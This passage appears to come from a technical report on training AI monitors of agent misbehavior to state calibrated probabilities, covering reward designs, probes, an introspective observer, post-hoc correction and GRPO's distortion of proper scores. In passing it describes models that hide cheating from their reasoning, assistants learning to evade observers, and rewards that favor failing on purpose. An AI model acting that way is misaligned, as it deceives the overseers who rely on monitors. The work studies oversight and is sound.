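They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems for about 120 steps and, in a separate run, on programming problems for about 90. They repeated the math experiment with two other models. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, averaged over five math tests or three programming tests. RLCR, the combined method they compared against, adds a Brier score to the reward for a right answer.

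| Model and tests | Right answers only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, math | 60.4%, 0.248 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 51.4%, 0.287 | 48.2%, 0.186 | 51.5%, 0.175 |
| Qwen3-14B, math | 64.3%, 0.217 | 59.8%, 0.140 | 64.5%, 0.135 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, math | 14.1%, 0.550 | 10.6%, 0.334 | 14.1%, 0.315 |

DCPO improves on RLCR mostly in accuracy, which is 3 to 5 percentage points higher in every row. Its calibration error is at most 0.02 lower. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the prompt, because the first Qwen3-8B model got only 57.4% on math when it also had to state its confidence, which its training hadn't required.

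Separating the rewards explains only part of DCPO's advantage over RLCR. When Ma and colleagues kept the rewards separate but set the target t to y alone, accuracy on math fell to 58.7%, so averaging over the group accounts for about half of the 4.3-point advantage. When they merged the two rewards instead, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error rose to 0.258. RLCR's calibration error is only 0.139, so the merged version is a poor stand-in for a combined reward that uses a proper score.

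Other experiments give mixed results on whether a combined reward lowers accuracy. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration as the weight on the Brier score changes. In the original RLCR experiments, accuracy on math fell by only 0.2 points. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a confidence reward that the model receives after it finishes reasoning, and reports fewer overconfident errors with no loss of accuracy.

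### The report that DCPO rewards most

Separating the rewards makes it optimal to report q honestly only if q's own reward is proper. Tan and colleagues objected that DCPO's absolute-difference reward isn't proper, and we can work out which report maximizes it. Ma and colleagues' theorem supporting DCPO assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

The expected absolute difference is smallest when q is the median of the target t. Suppose a model knows that each of its answers to a problem is right with probability p, but can't tell which ones are right. In a large group, the share of right answers is close to p, so the target is about p/2 for a wrong answer and (1+p)/2 for a right one. The median is whichever of these is more likely. In a group of eight, the share varies by chance, which changes the best report somewhat.

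| Belief p | Best report, large group | Best report, group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.375 |
| 0.51 | 0.755 | 0.625 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The reward favors overly decisive reports, much like a grader who prefers assertive text. DCPO's good calibration results suggest that the trained models didn't fully follow this incentive.

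A monitor would have a stronger incentive to exaggerate. If it writes eight reports on the same transcript, all eight share one label, y, which records whether the agent misbehaved. The group's average label is then also y, and the reward for reporting probability q becomes the negative absolute error, −|q−y|. Under that reward, a monitor of rare misbehavior would report 0 on nearly every case. The developer can fix this by rewarding the confidence tokens with a Brier score and leaving the masks as they are.

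*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps DCPO's separate credit but uses squared error. The program reads the model's confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of from a written number. It adjusts that ratio directly toward the target. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods on math and programming.

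Squared error still doesn't quite reward honest reports if the target includes the group average. Fan and colleagues prove that the best report is then a weighted average of the probability that this particular answer is right and the model's accuracy on the problem. With an even blend and groups of eight, the weights are 0.5625 and 0.4375. If an answer has a 0.8 chance of being right and the model gets the problem right 40% of the time, the best report is 0.625. For a monitor judging a fixed transcript, the target is y alone, so this bias disappears.

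The two groups also disagree about how finely DCPO's models distinguish cases. Ma and colleagues describe the stated confidences as balanced and continuous. When Fan and colleagues tested DCPO, they found that the confidences clustered on a few values, as concentrated as if the model used fewer than ten values equally often, and that right and wrong answers often shared the same value. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) improved calibration and discrimination for DCPO and four other methods by first teaching the model to use a wider range of confidences (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*). An operator who needs to tell 0.01 from 0.03 should therefore check which numbers a trained monitor states.

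### A probe on the judge's internal states

A developer can separate the two more completely by leaving the judge unchanged and training a second, much smaller model to produce the probability. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) does this with a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a language model at one point in its processing. The paper's judges reason about two responses and pick the better one. The probe uses the judge's internal state at the last token to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. Its training minimizes the Brier penalty.

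The probes were trained on about 23,000 pairs of responses, some with objectively right answers and some with human preferences. On new pairs with objectively right answers, the probes' calibration error ranged from 0.018 to 0.075 across six judges, compared with 0.074 to 0.213 for the judges' stated confidence. A probe also needs only one answer from the judge, whereas estimating confidence from agreement among ten answers takes ten times the computation.

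The next table covers two test sets not used to train the probes. The last column is the area under the ROC curve. The "J1" judges are versions fine-tuned for judging.

| Judge | JudgeBench error: stated | JudgeBench error: probe | RewardBench error: stated | RewardBench error: probe | Probe's discrimination on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 | 0.52 |
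| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 | 0.71 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.190 | 0.55 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.63 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.128 | 0.69 |

The probes were better calibrated than the judges' stated confidence on JudgeBench but worse on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges are right more often on RewardBench, so the probes' cautious estimates are too low, while the judges' usual high confidence happens to be about right. A monitor's probe could have a similar problem after moving from training cases to real traffic, where misbehavior is rarer.

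Discrimination on JudgeBench is weak even where calibration is good. The Llama 70B probe has a calibration error of 0.077, but it ranks a right verdict above a wrong one only 58% of the time. An operator who wanted to send doubtful verdicts to a human reviewer would get little help from the probe.

Training a probe also can't make the judge investigate better, because it doesn't change the judge. If the judge doesn't open a log file, its internal state contains nothing about the file's contents, and even the best possible probe can only report the probability that the other evidence supports. This follows from the design, so it needs no experiment. To improve the investigation, the developer has to train the judge some other way and then retrain the probe, since further training can change what the judge's internal states mean.

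### An observer that shares the model's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) separates the roles but keeps them in one model. It gives Qwen3.6-27B an "observer" that answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and can use the internal states behind the assistant's answers, but the assistant never sees those questions or the observer's replies.

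The observer first learned from about 45,000 example answers, then was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In this second stage, some questions described a change to a user's message and asked how often the assistant would then show a certain behavior. The observer's reward was 1 − (q−t)², a shifted Brier score, where q was its predicted rate and t was the rate in ten sampled responses. The other questions were multiple choice, and the observer received a reward for the right choice and a bonus of 0.01 for correct formatting.

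The researchers smoothed the rate slightly by setting t to (k+½)/11 when the behavior occurred in k of the ten samples. The best report for a behavior with true probability p is therefore (10p+½)/11, which is about 0.064 when p is 0.02. The best report is never below 0.045, so an alarm set at 0.02 would sound even for a behavior that never occurs. Anyone who knows the formula can convert the report back to p.

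The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of behavior that it hadn't trained on, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tests. When it reasoned and then stated a probability, its average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.719 before reinforcement learning to 0.823 afterward. GLM-5.3, a much larger model that read the transcripts from outside, scored 0.822. When the observer answered without reasoning and the researchers took the score from its token probabilities, it reached 0.907, compared with 0.828 for GLM-5.3 in the same setting.

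These results measure only ranking, not calibration, which the Brier score is also supposed to encourage.

When the researchers gave the assistant itself nearly the same training and asked it about its own conduct, it scored 0.877, so a separate role helped a little. Two larger outside models trained on the observer's example answers scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The observer seems to do well largely because it shares weights with the assistant, but sharing weights also means that training one role can change the other.

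### How training one output changes another

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two causes of this "feedback spillover," a term it takes from Marks and colleagues. First, the same weights produce different kinds of text, so an update that changes one kind can change others. Second, what a model writes in one part of its output is correlated with what it writes elsewhere. For example, penalizing a model for mentioning cheating in its final answer can also make it stop mentioning cheating in its reasoning while it continues to cheat.

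The observer experiment gives the clearest evidence for the first route. The assistant changed even though the researchers regularly trained it back toward its original behavior. Its median response shrank from 178 words to 140 on one set of prompts and from 462 to 314 on another. It also became easier to monitor, with the area under the ROC curve for direct questions about its conduct rising from 0.776 to 0.892. Its scores on most capability tests changed little.

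That spillover was mostly welcome, but it went from the observer to the assistant. The researchers think spillover in the opposite direction is plausible, but they didn't test it. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

DCPO offers weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only for right answers, then for 80 more steps with only a Brier reward for its confidence. Its math accuracy ended at 56.3%. Before those 80 steps, it had scored 60.4%, or 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, so the loss could be as small as 1.1 points. The loss may also have come from the Brier reward acting on the model's reasoning, where it can reward failing on purpose.

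None of these experiments measured how far a reward for explanations moves a separately scored probability, but a rough calculation shows that even a small effect could matter. Earlier, a grader who preferred decisive text moved reports by 0.1 under a Brier score with λ = 1. If the developer separates the rewards and a tenth of that effect still reaches q, reports move by 0.01. That is a large improvement, but a monitor with a belief of 0.025 would then report 0.015, and an alarm set at 0.02 would not go off.

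The second route matters when the monitor writes its reasons before its number. If a grade makes those reasons more assertive, the monitor chooses q after reading its own assertive text. The proper score still rewards it for discounting the tone, so in theory q stays honest. But the monitor may need a lot of training to learn this, and the grade could also lead it to leave out doubts that would have helped it judge the case. A simple precaution is to have the monitor state q first and write the graded explanation afterward.

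### Rewarding the investigation and the explanation

DCPO's masks would be a poor fit for a monitor's investigation because they would reward the reasoning only when the verdict is right. If 2% of cases are misbehavior, a monitor that always writes "clear" is already right 98% of the time. The look described earlier, which raised the belief to 0.1 in a fifth of cases, never changes which verdict is more likely, so it would add nothing to the reward, whereas it adds a little under the Brier score.

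The developer can use the proper score to train both the monitor's investigation and the probability it reports, because a monitor judging a fixed transcript can't gain by failing on purpose. The observer was trained in roughly this way. The score for its final prediction also trained the reasoning before it, and the average length of that reasoning grew from 600 tokens to 1,700. But most of its questions weren't about rare events, so it had a stronger incentive to reason than a monitor in ordinary traffic would have.

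A proper score doesn't reward the monitor for writing an explanation that a reviewer can use. Two monitors that both state 0.3 on the same case get the same score, even if one cites the suspicious command and the other writes nothing. Nobody has measured how much worse explanations get under such a reward. The observer's free-form answers were not evaluated for accuracy.

Supporters of separation would add a second reward that trains only the explanation. This also solves a problem with checking that the text and the number agree. In the earlier example, the check caused the grader's preference for decisive text to affect q as well, so a monitor that believed 0.6 stated 0.7. If the monitor states q first, and the grade and the check train only the explanation, the best q is 0.6. The text then conveys 0.7, and making the check ten times as strict lowers that to 0.61.

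That result assumes no spillover through shared weights. A developer who doesn't want to rely on that assumption can have a different model write the explanation from the transcript and the final q, though the reasons it gives may have nothing to do with how the monitor arrived at q.

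## The case for correcting the probability afterwards

Combining the rewards safely and rewarding the probability separately both require the developer to design the training carefully. It might be more practical to let bonuses and explanation credit distort the stated probability, then use labeled cases to work out what each number means. If it rains on 40% of the days when a forecaster says 60%, the forecast is still useful to anyone who knows this.

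### When only the order matters

Many operators never treat the monitor's number as a probability. An operator who accepts alarms on 1% of innocent cases, for example, can run the monitor on innocent traffic and set the alarm threshold at the number that only 1% of those cases exceed. If training had doubled the odds in every report, the threshold would rise too, and the alarm would sound on the same cases. A team that reads the 50 most suspicious transcripts each day would also read the same ones.

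Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any strictly increasing correction leaves the area under the ROC curve unchanged, because it keeps the cases in the same order.

The argument fails if the distortion creates tied reports, which a bonus for crossing the alarm threshold can do. Suppose 5% of innocent cases get the same report and none gets a higher one. An operator who tolerates 1% false alarms then has to flag a random fifth of the tied cases, or none of them.

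A ranking also isn't enough for an operator who weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm, or who combines reports from two monitors. These operators need to turn the distorted number back into a probability.

### Fitting a correction

Platt scaling works on the log odds, ln(q/(1−q)), which are 0 for a report of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. The developer multiplies the log odds by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back to a probability. A program chooses the a and b that give the best logarithmic score on labeled cases. An a below 1 makes reports less extreme, and a negative b lowers them all. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that only divides the log odds by a "temperature" T, so a report of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

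Isotonic regression corrects stated probabilities without assuming a formula. It replaces each one with the rate of misbehavior among labeled cases that got similar reports, with the constraint that the corrected probability can't fall as the stated one rises. Suppose a monitor reported 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for 100 cases each, and 1, 4, 2 and 10 of those cases, respectively, were misbehavior. The rate falls from 4% to 2% between the middle two groups, so the method merges them and gives both 3%. The four reports become 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.1.

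Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it needs fewer labels than isotonic regression, but it works badly if the distortion doesn't match the sigmoid curve it fits. Isotonic regression can fit any increasing curve, but whenever it merges neighboring scores, it creates ties between cases that the monitor had ranked.

### Which distortions a correction can undo

Dividing the reported odds by m exactly undoes the effect of counting misbehavior cases m times. This is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −ln m, so with enough labeled cases, fitting a and b will recover the correction even if nobody recorded m.

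Overweighting can preserve information about rare misbehavior. If a monitor can state only whole percentages, an honest one trained on the Brier score reports 0 for beliefs of both 0.002 and 0.004. With m = 5, it reports 0.01 and 0.02, so the two beliefs can still be distinguished after correction.

Under the Brier score, dividing reports by 1.25 undoes the effect of a credit of 0.5q on misbehavior cases, but only for beliefs up to 0.8, because all higher beliefs are reported as 1. Platt scaling fits this distortion poorly, and isotonic regression would do better. To recover beliefs of 0.02, 0.4 and 0.76, Platt scaling would have to lower the log odds by 0.23, 0.41 and 1.79, and no single slope and intercept can produce all three changes.

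The table applies the same test to earlier examples, all with a Brier score and λ = 1.

| What the developer added | Correction | Beliefs it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior counted 5 times | Divide the odds by 5 | None |
| Credit of 0.5q on misbehavior | Divide by 1.25 | Above 0.8 |
| Absolute-error penalty with weight 0.2 | Add 0.1, then divide by 1.2 | Below 0.083 or above 0.917 |
| Credit of up to 0.1 for decisive text | Move 0.1 toward 0.5 | Below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
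| Bonus of 0.5 for an alarm at 0.5 | None for the tied reports | 0.191 to 0.5 |
| Bonus and penalty of 0.5 for an alarm at 0.02 | None for the tied reports | 0.02 to 0.374 |
| Reward of −0.1 for an unreadable answer | None | 0.113 to 0.887 |

A correction can still make tied reports calibrated on average. With the bonus for an alarm at 0.5, suppose the beliefs from 0.191 to 0.5 are evenly spread. Then about 35% of the cases reported as 0.5 are misbehavior, so the correction changes 0.5 to 0.35. On those cases, the average Brier reward is still 0.008 lower than with honest reports, because different beliefs, such as 0.2 and 0.49, get the same number.

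How much the ties matter depends on where the operator wants the alarm. With the equal bonus and penalty at 0.02, the tied reports are all just under 0.02, so an operator who notices this can lower the alarm slightly and catch all the tied cases. But the operator can't set an alarm at a belief of 0.1, and a reviewer can't tell which of the tied cases to read first.

The distortion may also differ between kinds of cases. Suppose a monitor judges some cases for sabotage and others for petty violations, and the developer counts each case of real sabotage five times in the score. The monitor then reports 0.5 for sabotage when it believes the probability is 0.17, while its reports for petty violations still match its beliefs. A sabotage case reported at 0.5 therefore ranks above a petty violation reported at 0.3, even though the monitor believes the petty violation is more likely. The developer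 can undo this by fitting a separate correction for each kind of case, but not if the distortion depends on something nobody recorded, such as how much a grader liked the writing.

### Adjusting for a different base rate

A developer who trains a monitor on an even mix of misbehavior and innocent cases can adjust its reports for real traffic with one formula:

corrected odds = stated odds × (base-rate odds in real traffic) / (base-rate odds in training).

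A reported probability of 0.9 is odds of 9:1. The base-rate odds were 1:1 in training and are 1:99 where 1% of cases are misbehavior. Correcting for this difference multiplies the reported odds by 1/99, which gives odds of 1:11, or a probability of about 0.083.

| Stated probability | 10% misbehavior | 1% misbehavior | 0.1% misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
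| 0.99 | 0.917 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.91 | 0.5 |

If 1% of cases are misbehavior, an operator who wants the alarm to sound when the true probability of misbehavior reaches 0.02 should set the threshold for the monitor's reported confidence at 0.67.

The formula needs the real base rate, which is hard to measure when misbehavior is rare. If a reviewer reads 1,000 random transcripts and finds 10 cases of misbehavior, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected probability for a report of 0.9 could then be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.14.

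The formula also assumes that only the mix of misbehavior and innocent cases changes, and that each kind looks the same in real traffic as it did in training. Afrin and Shihab tested how much this matters for language models that judge whether answers are correct. In a simulation where only the mix changed, an adjustment based on the true rates lowered the average Brier penalty from 0.233 to 0.173. A method that estimates the new rate from the stated probabilities, without labels, lowered it to 0.214. But when Afrin and Shihab moved judges between real tasks, the label-free method, applied after Platt scaling, gave worse probabilities than no correction at all in 49% of cases.

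### How well calibrated existing monitors are

Some of the closest evidence concerns Jev, a commercial model that answers set questions about an input with probabilities instead of text. Its vendor, TypeSafe AI, calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions." AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile of the company, repeats that name but doesn't describe the reward. The vendor doesn't appear to have published the details either, so it is unclear whether the reward was a proper score alone or included other terms.

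*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, including deception, reward hacking and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent). On the 31 benchmarks that allowed a general yes-or-no question, Jev's median area under the ROC curve was 0.886. Its median calibration error was 0.168, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of 0.074 by chance alone on such small samples.

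Pooling the benchmarks gave a calibration error of only 0.047. Within individual benchmarks, Jev's average probability differed from the actual failure rate by a median of 0.125, but these errors largely canceled out in the pool. A monitor can therefore look well calibrated on a mix of misbehavior even when its probabilities are wrong for most kinds of misbehavior in it.

Estimating each benchmark's base rate without labels made Jev's decisions worse. Choosing an alarm threshold from ten labeled cases usually improved them, raising the median F1 score from 0.706 to 0.793. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. On benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, though, choosing the threshold this way lowered F1 by 0.025.

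A correction also reproduces any faults in the labels it is fitted to. Guo and colleagues examined cases where Jev confidently disagreed with the labels and found that the labels in one benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) recorded whether the answer was correct, not whether it was sycophantic. Fitting a correction to those labels would make Jev's reports less accurate as probabilities of sycophancy.

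*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compares Jev with other models. Each cell in the table gives the calibration error, then the area under the ROC curve. In these test sets, 44% to 50% of cases were positive, far more than in ordinary traffic.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Prompt injection | Unsafe agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.034, 0.963 | 0.185, 0.947 | 0.076, 0.768 |
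| GPT-6-Luna | 0.103, 0.925 | 0.262, 0.888 | 0.230, 0.842 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.085, 0.950 | 0.474, 0.968 | not tested |
| Kev-0.8B as released | 0.121, 0.835 | 0.225, 0.944 | 0.255, 0.457 |
| Kev-0.8B after fine-tuning | 0.119, 0.934 | 0.024, 0.995 | 0.059, 0.938 |

On the agent transcripts, which are the closest to a monitor's work, Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6-Luna but worse at ranking. An operator with labeled cases might therefore prefer GPT-6-Luna, because a correction can improve its calibration but not Jev's ranking. Fine-tuning Kev-0.8B, a small open model, on about 10,000 examples improved both its calibration and its ranking.

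Qwen3Guard's results on prompt injection are a strong argument for correcting the probability afterwards. Among the prompts to which it gave an attack probability below 0.15, 47.8% were attacks. An operator who let those prompts through would have expected at most 15%. When Messoudi and Mansar instead set the threshold using labeled cases, 13.5% of the prompts let through were attacks, and the guardrail still let through 93.1% of harmless prompts.

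They chose that threshold with a procedure called Learn Then Test, which accepts a threshold only if the labeled cases give strong evidence that the share of bad cases among those let through is within the operator's limit. Across all models, datasets and limits, this share on new test cases exceeded the limit in 7.8% of the settings where the procedure chose a usable threshold. When they took stated probabilities at face value, it exceeded the limit in 42%. When they picked the threshold that looked best on the labeled cases, it exceeded the limit in 52%, though usually by a small amount.

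Learn Then Test found no acceptable threshold in 129 of 282 settings, and it needs many labels when the limit is low. For a limit of 2% at the confidence level used, the operator needs at least 114 labeled cases below the threshold, even if none of them is misbehavior.

Temperature scaling can correct a lot of overconfidence with a single number. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on whether to flag about 1,400 pieces of content, roughly half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, and fitting a temperature for each model cut its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But the correction changed no decisions, because temperature scaling leaves a report of 0.5 unchanged and moves no other report across 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless content both before and after the correction.

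Hu fitted and tested the temperatures on the same even mix, so a developer would still have to adjust the rescaled probabilities for the base rate in real traffic. The smallest fitted temperature, 2.7, turns a stated 0.02 into 0.19. Without that adjustment, an alarm set at 0.02 would go off for cases that hardly looked suspicious. Adjusting 0.19 for a base rate of 1% lowers it to about 0.0024.

Prompting can also improve calibration. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether a source supported a piece of text, and how confident they were. With an ordinary prompt, the calibration error ranged from 0.080 to 0.177. Warning the models in the prompt that they had been overconfident, and telling them to argue both sides, reduced the error to between 0.033 and 0.135. Nearly all of the improvement came from the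 warning. Newer models weren't reliably better calibrated. GPT-5.4 had an error of 0.091 even with the improved prompt, compared with 0.041 for the older GPT-4o.

### Whether a correction works on new kinds of cases

A developer fits a correction to labeled cases but uses it on other cases. Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections carry over between eight kinds of task, including math, coding and summarization. Judge models stated the probability that an answer was correct. The table covers the main experiment, which used eight small judges and tested 448 transfers of a correction from one kind of task to another. A negative change in the Brier penalty is an improvement.

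| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier penalty | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | 24 from another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Temperature scaling transferred well between tasks, but the uncorrected reports were easy to improve on. Their average Brier penalty was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always stating 0.5. Temperature scaling lowered it to about 0.267 with labels from another task and 0.243 with labels from the new one. Much of the gain probably came from pulling very overconfident reports toward 0.5, which requires little knowledge of the new task.

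Platt scaling did poorly partly because there were too few labels. In a fifth of the fits on another task, the slope a was almost zero, so the corrected probability was nearly the same for every case. A developer with thousands of labels could avoid this problem, but the intercept b would still reflect the base rate of the task it was fitted on.

Corrections fitted on another task did more harm to models that were better judges to begin with. For four larger models, with an average starting penalty of 0.299, Platt scaling fitted on another task made 55% of transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and the same kind of correction raised its penalty by 0.052 on average. Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task lowered its penalty by 0.052 and made no transfer worse. This is only one model, but the result suggests that a developer with a fairly well-calibrated monitor should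 be wary of correcting it with labels from a different kind of case.

The difference in the rate of correct answers between the two tasks was a weak warning sign of a bad transfer. Its correlation with the change in the Brier penalty was 0.25 in the main experiment, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can use unlabeled examples alone to guarantee calibration on new cases. Suppose all the new cases look the same to the monitor, and either 25% or 75% of them are misbehavior. The correction has to assign the same probability in both situations, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

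This is a serious limitation for monitors, because the labeled cases usually come from misbehavior someone already caught or planted. A correction fitted on cases of test tampering may be wrong for a kind of sabotage that nobody has labeled. Collecting new labels is slow if misbehavior is rare. At a base rate of 1%, 16 random transcripts have an 85% chance of containing no misbehavior, and a reviewer would have to read about 1,600 to find 16 cases.

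The audit's judges graded answers instead of looking for misbehavior, so the exact percentages may not apply to monitors. A developer can run a similar test by leaving out one kind of labeled misbehavior at a time, fitting the correction on the rest, and checking it on the kind left out. If the correction often fails this test, the operator shouldn't rely on it for misbehavior that differs even more from the labeled cases.

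## How the training algorithm can distort a proper score

Under a proper score, a monitor maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly, but a training algorithm adjusts the model using individual rewards, not the expected reward directly. GRPO, which several of the studies above used, includes a step that can favor dishonest reports even when the reward is a proper score with no added terms.

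Distortion from the training algorithm affects all three ways of handling added terms. A combined reward and a separate score both depend on the algorithm preserving the score's incentive. A later correction can work only if the trained monitor still reports different confidence when its beliefs differ.

### How GRPO turns rewards into adjustments

For each case, GRPO works as follows:

1. The monitor writes a group of outputs, often between 4 and 16.
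2. The program calculates each output's reward.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary. The final number is the output's "advantage."
5. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely.

All the outputs in a group concern the same case, so they share the same label y. The spread of rewards within a group is usually different for misbehavior cases than for innocent ones, so the fourth step divides by a different number for each label.

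Suppose a monitor's evidence supports a 0.2 probability of misbehavior, and its group contains reports of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, each given a Brier reward. The last two columns average over the two outcomes, using that probability.

| Report | Reward if misbehavior | Reward if innocent | Average advantage without dividing | Average advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.81 | −0.01 | −0.003 | +0.64 |
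| 0.2 (honest) | −0.64 | −0.04 | +0.007 | +0.17 |
| 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.003 | −0.81 |

Training strengthens only the honest report without the division by the standard deviation, but strengthens the report of 0.1 most with it. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.131 if the case is misbehavior and 0.033 if it is innocent, so dividing by it reduces the weight of misbehavior cases relative to innocent ones by a factor of about four.

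### Why the division favors extreme reports

The distortion follows from the form that all smooth proper rules share. Suppose the reports in a group are all close to some value q. As the report increases, the reward rises at a rate of (1−q)w(q) on a misbehavior case and falls at a rate of q·w(q) on an innocent case. In each case, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is proportional to that rate, so dividing by it cancels the rate.

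A report one standard deviation above the group's average then has an advantage of about +1 if the case is misbehavior and −1 if it is innocent. For a monitor with belief p, the average is

p − (1−p) = 2p − 1.

This expression contains neither q nor w(q), because the factors that made the rule proper have canceled. The remaining incentive is the same as that of the negative absolute error, −|q−y|. Training pushes the report up if the belief is above one half and down if it is below, however extreme the report already is.

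With only two outputs in a group, this holds even when the reports are far apart. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The higher report wins if the case is misbehavior and the lower one wins if it is innocent, so under a monitor's belief of 0.2 that the case is misbehavior, the lower report wins 80% of the time.

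### Overconfidence in two experiments

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this by training models to predict yes-or-no outcomes, with the logarithmic score as the reward. They compared GRPO with three alternatives that don't divide by the group's standard deviation: GRPO with that division removed; RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group; and PPO, which subtracts a second trained model's prediction of the reward.

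The first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. A very simple model learned to state a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real experiments that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of single genes. It stated the probability that each reduction would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity.

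| Training method | Simulated: calibration error | Simulated: discrimination | Simulated: accuracy | CRISPR: calibration error | CRISPR: discrimination | CRISPR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

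In the simulation, the model trained with ordinary GRPO assigned the lowest allowed probability to every category with a true rate below one half and the highest to every category with a true rate above it. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these probabilities give a calibration error of 0.24, almost exactly what Bereket and Leskovec measured.

Accuracy barely changed because it depends only on whether a report is above or below one half. Discrimination fell because categories with different rates got the same report.

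Bereket and Leskovec also calculated how the distortion develops. When a model's reports are spread evenly over the whole range, the division causes almost no distortion, because the rewards vary equally under both outcomes. As the reports gather around the true probability, the division begins to favor more extreme reports, and this effect strengthens as the reports become more extreme. They found a similar pattern in the advantages for the Brier score and suspect it holds for strictly proper rules generally. The cancellation above supports this for any smooth rule, at least when the reports in a group are close together.

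### The shifted target

Ye and colleagues worked out which probability training aims for when GRPO includes the division. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards across the monitor's possible reports if the case is misbehavior, and σ₀ the same if it is innocent. For two outcomes and large groups, the target is

(p/σ₁) / [p/σ₁ + (1−p)/σ₀].

If p = 0.7, σ₁ = 0.1 and σ₀ = 0.2, the target is 7/(7 + 1.5), or about 0.82. This ignores the tiny constant that GRPO adds to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

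The target odds equal the believed odds times σ₀/σ₁, as if the developer had counted each misbehavior case σ₀/σ₁ times. This multiplier depends on the monitor's current reports, so it changes during training, and dividing the final odds by a fixed number won't undo it.

When the reports are close together, σ₀/σ₁ equals the odds of the current report. If a monitor honestly states 0.2, or odds of 1:4, its target is therefore odds of 1:16, or about 0.06. Once it states 0.06, its target falls to 1:64, or about 0.015.

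Ye and colleagues prove that the target is more extreme than the belief if the rewards for likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations. Otherwise the target can be less extreme, and with more than two outcomes it can also shift probability from one outcome to another. For example, suppose a monitor believes the probability of misbehavior is 0.7 and usually states 0.7, but occasionally states 0. Stating 0 instead of 0.7 changes the Brier reward by 0.91 on misbehavior and 0.49 on innocent cases, so the reward varies more for misbehavior, the likelier outcome. The target is then about 0.56.

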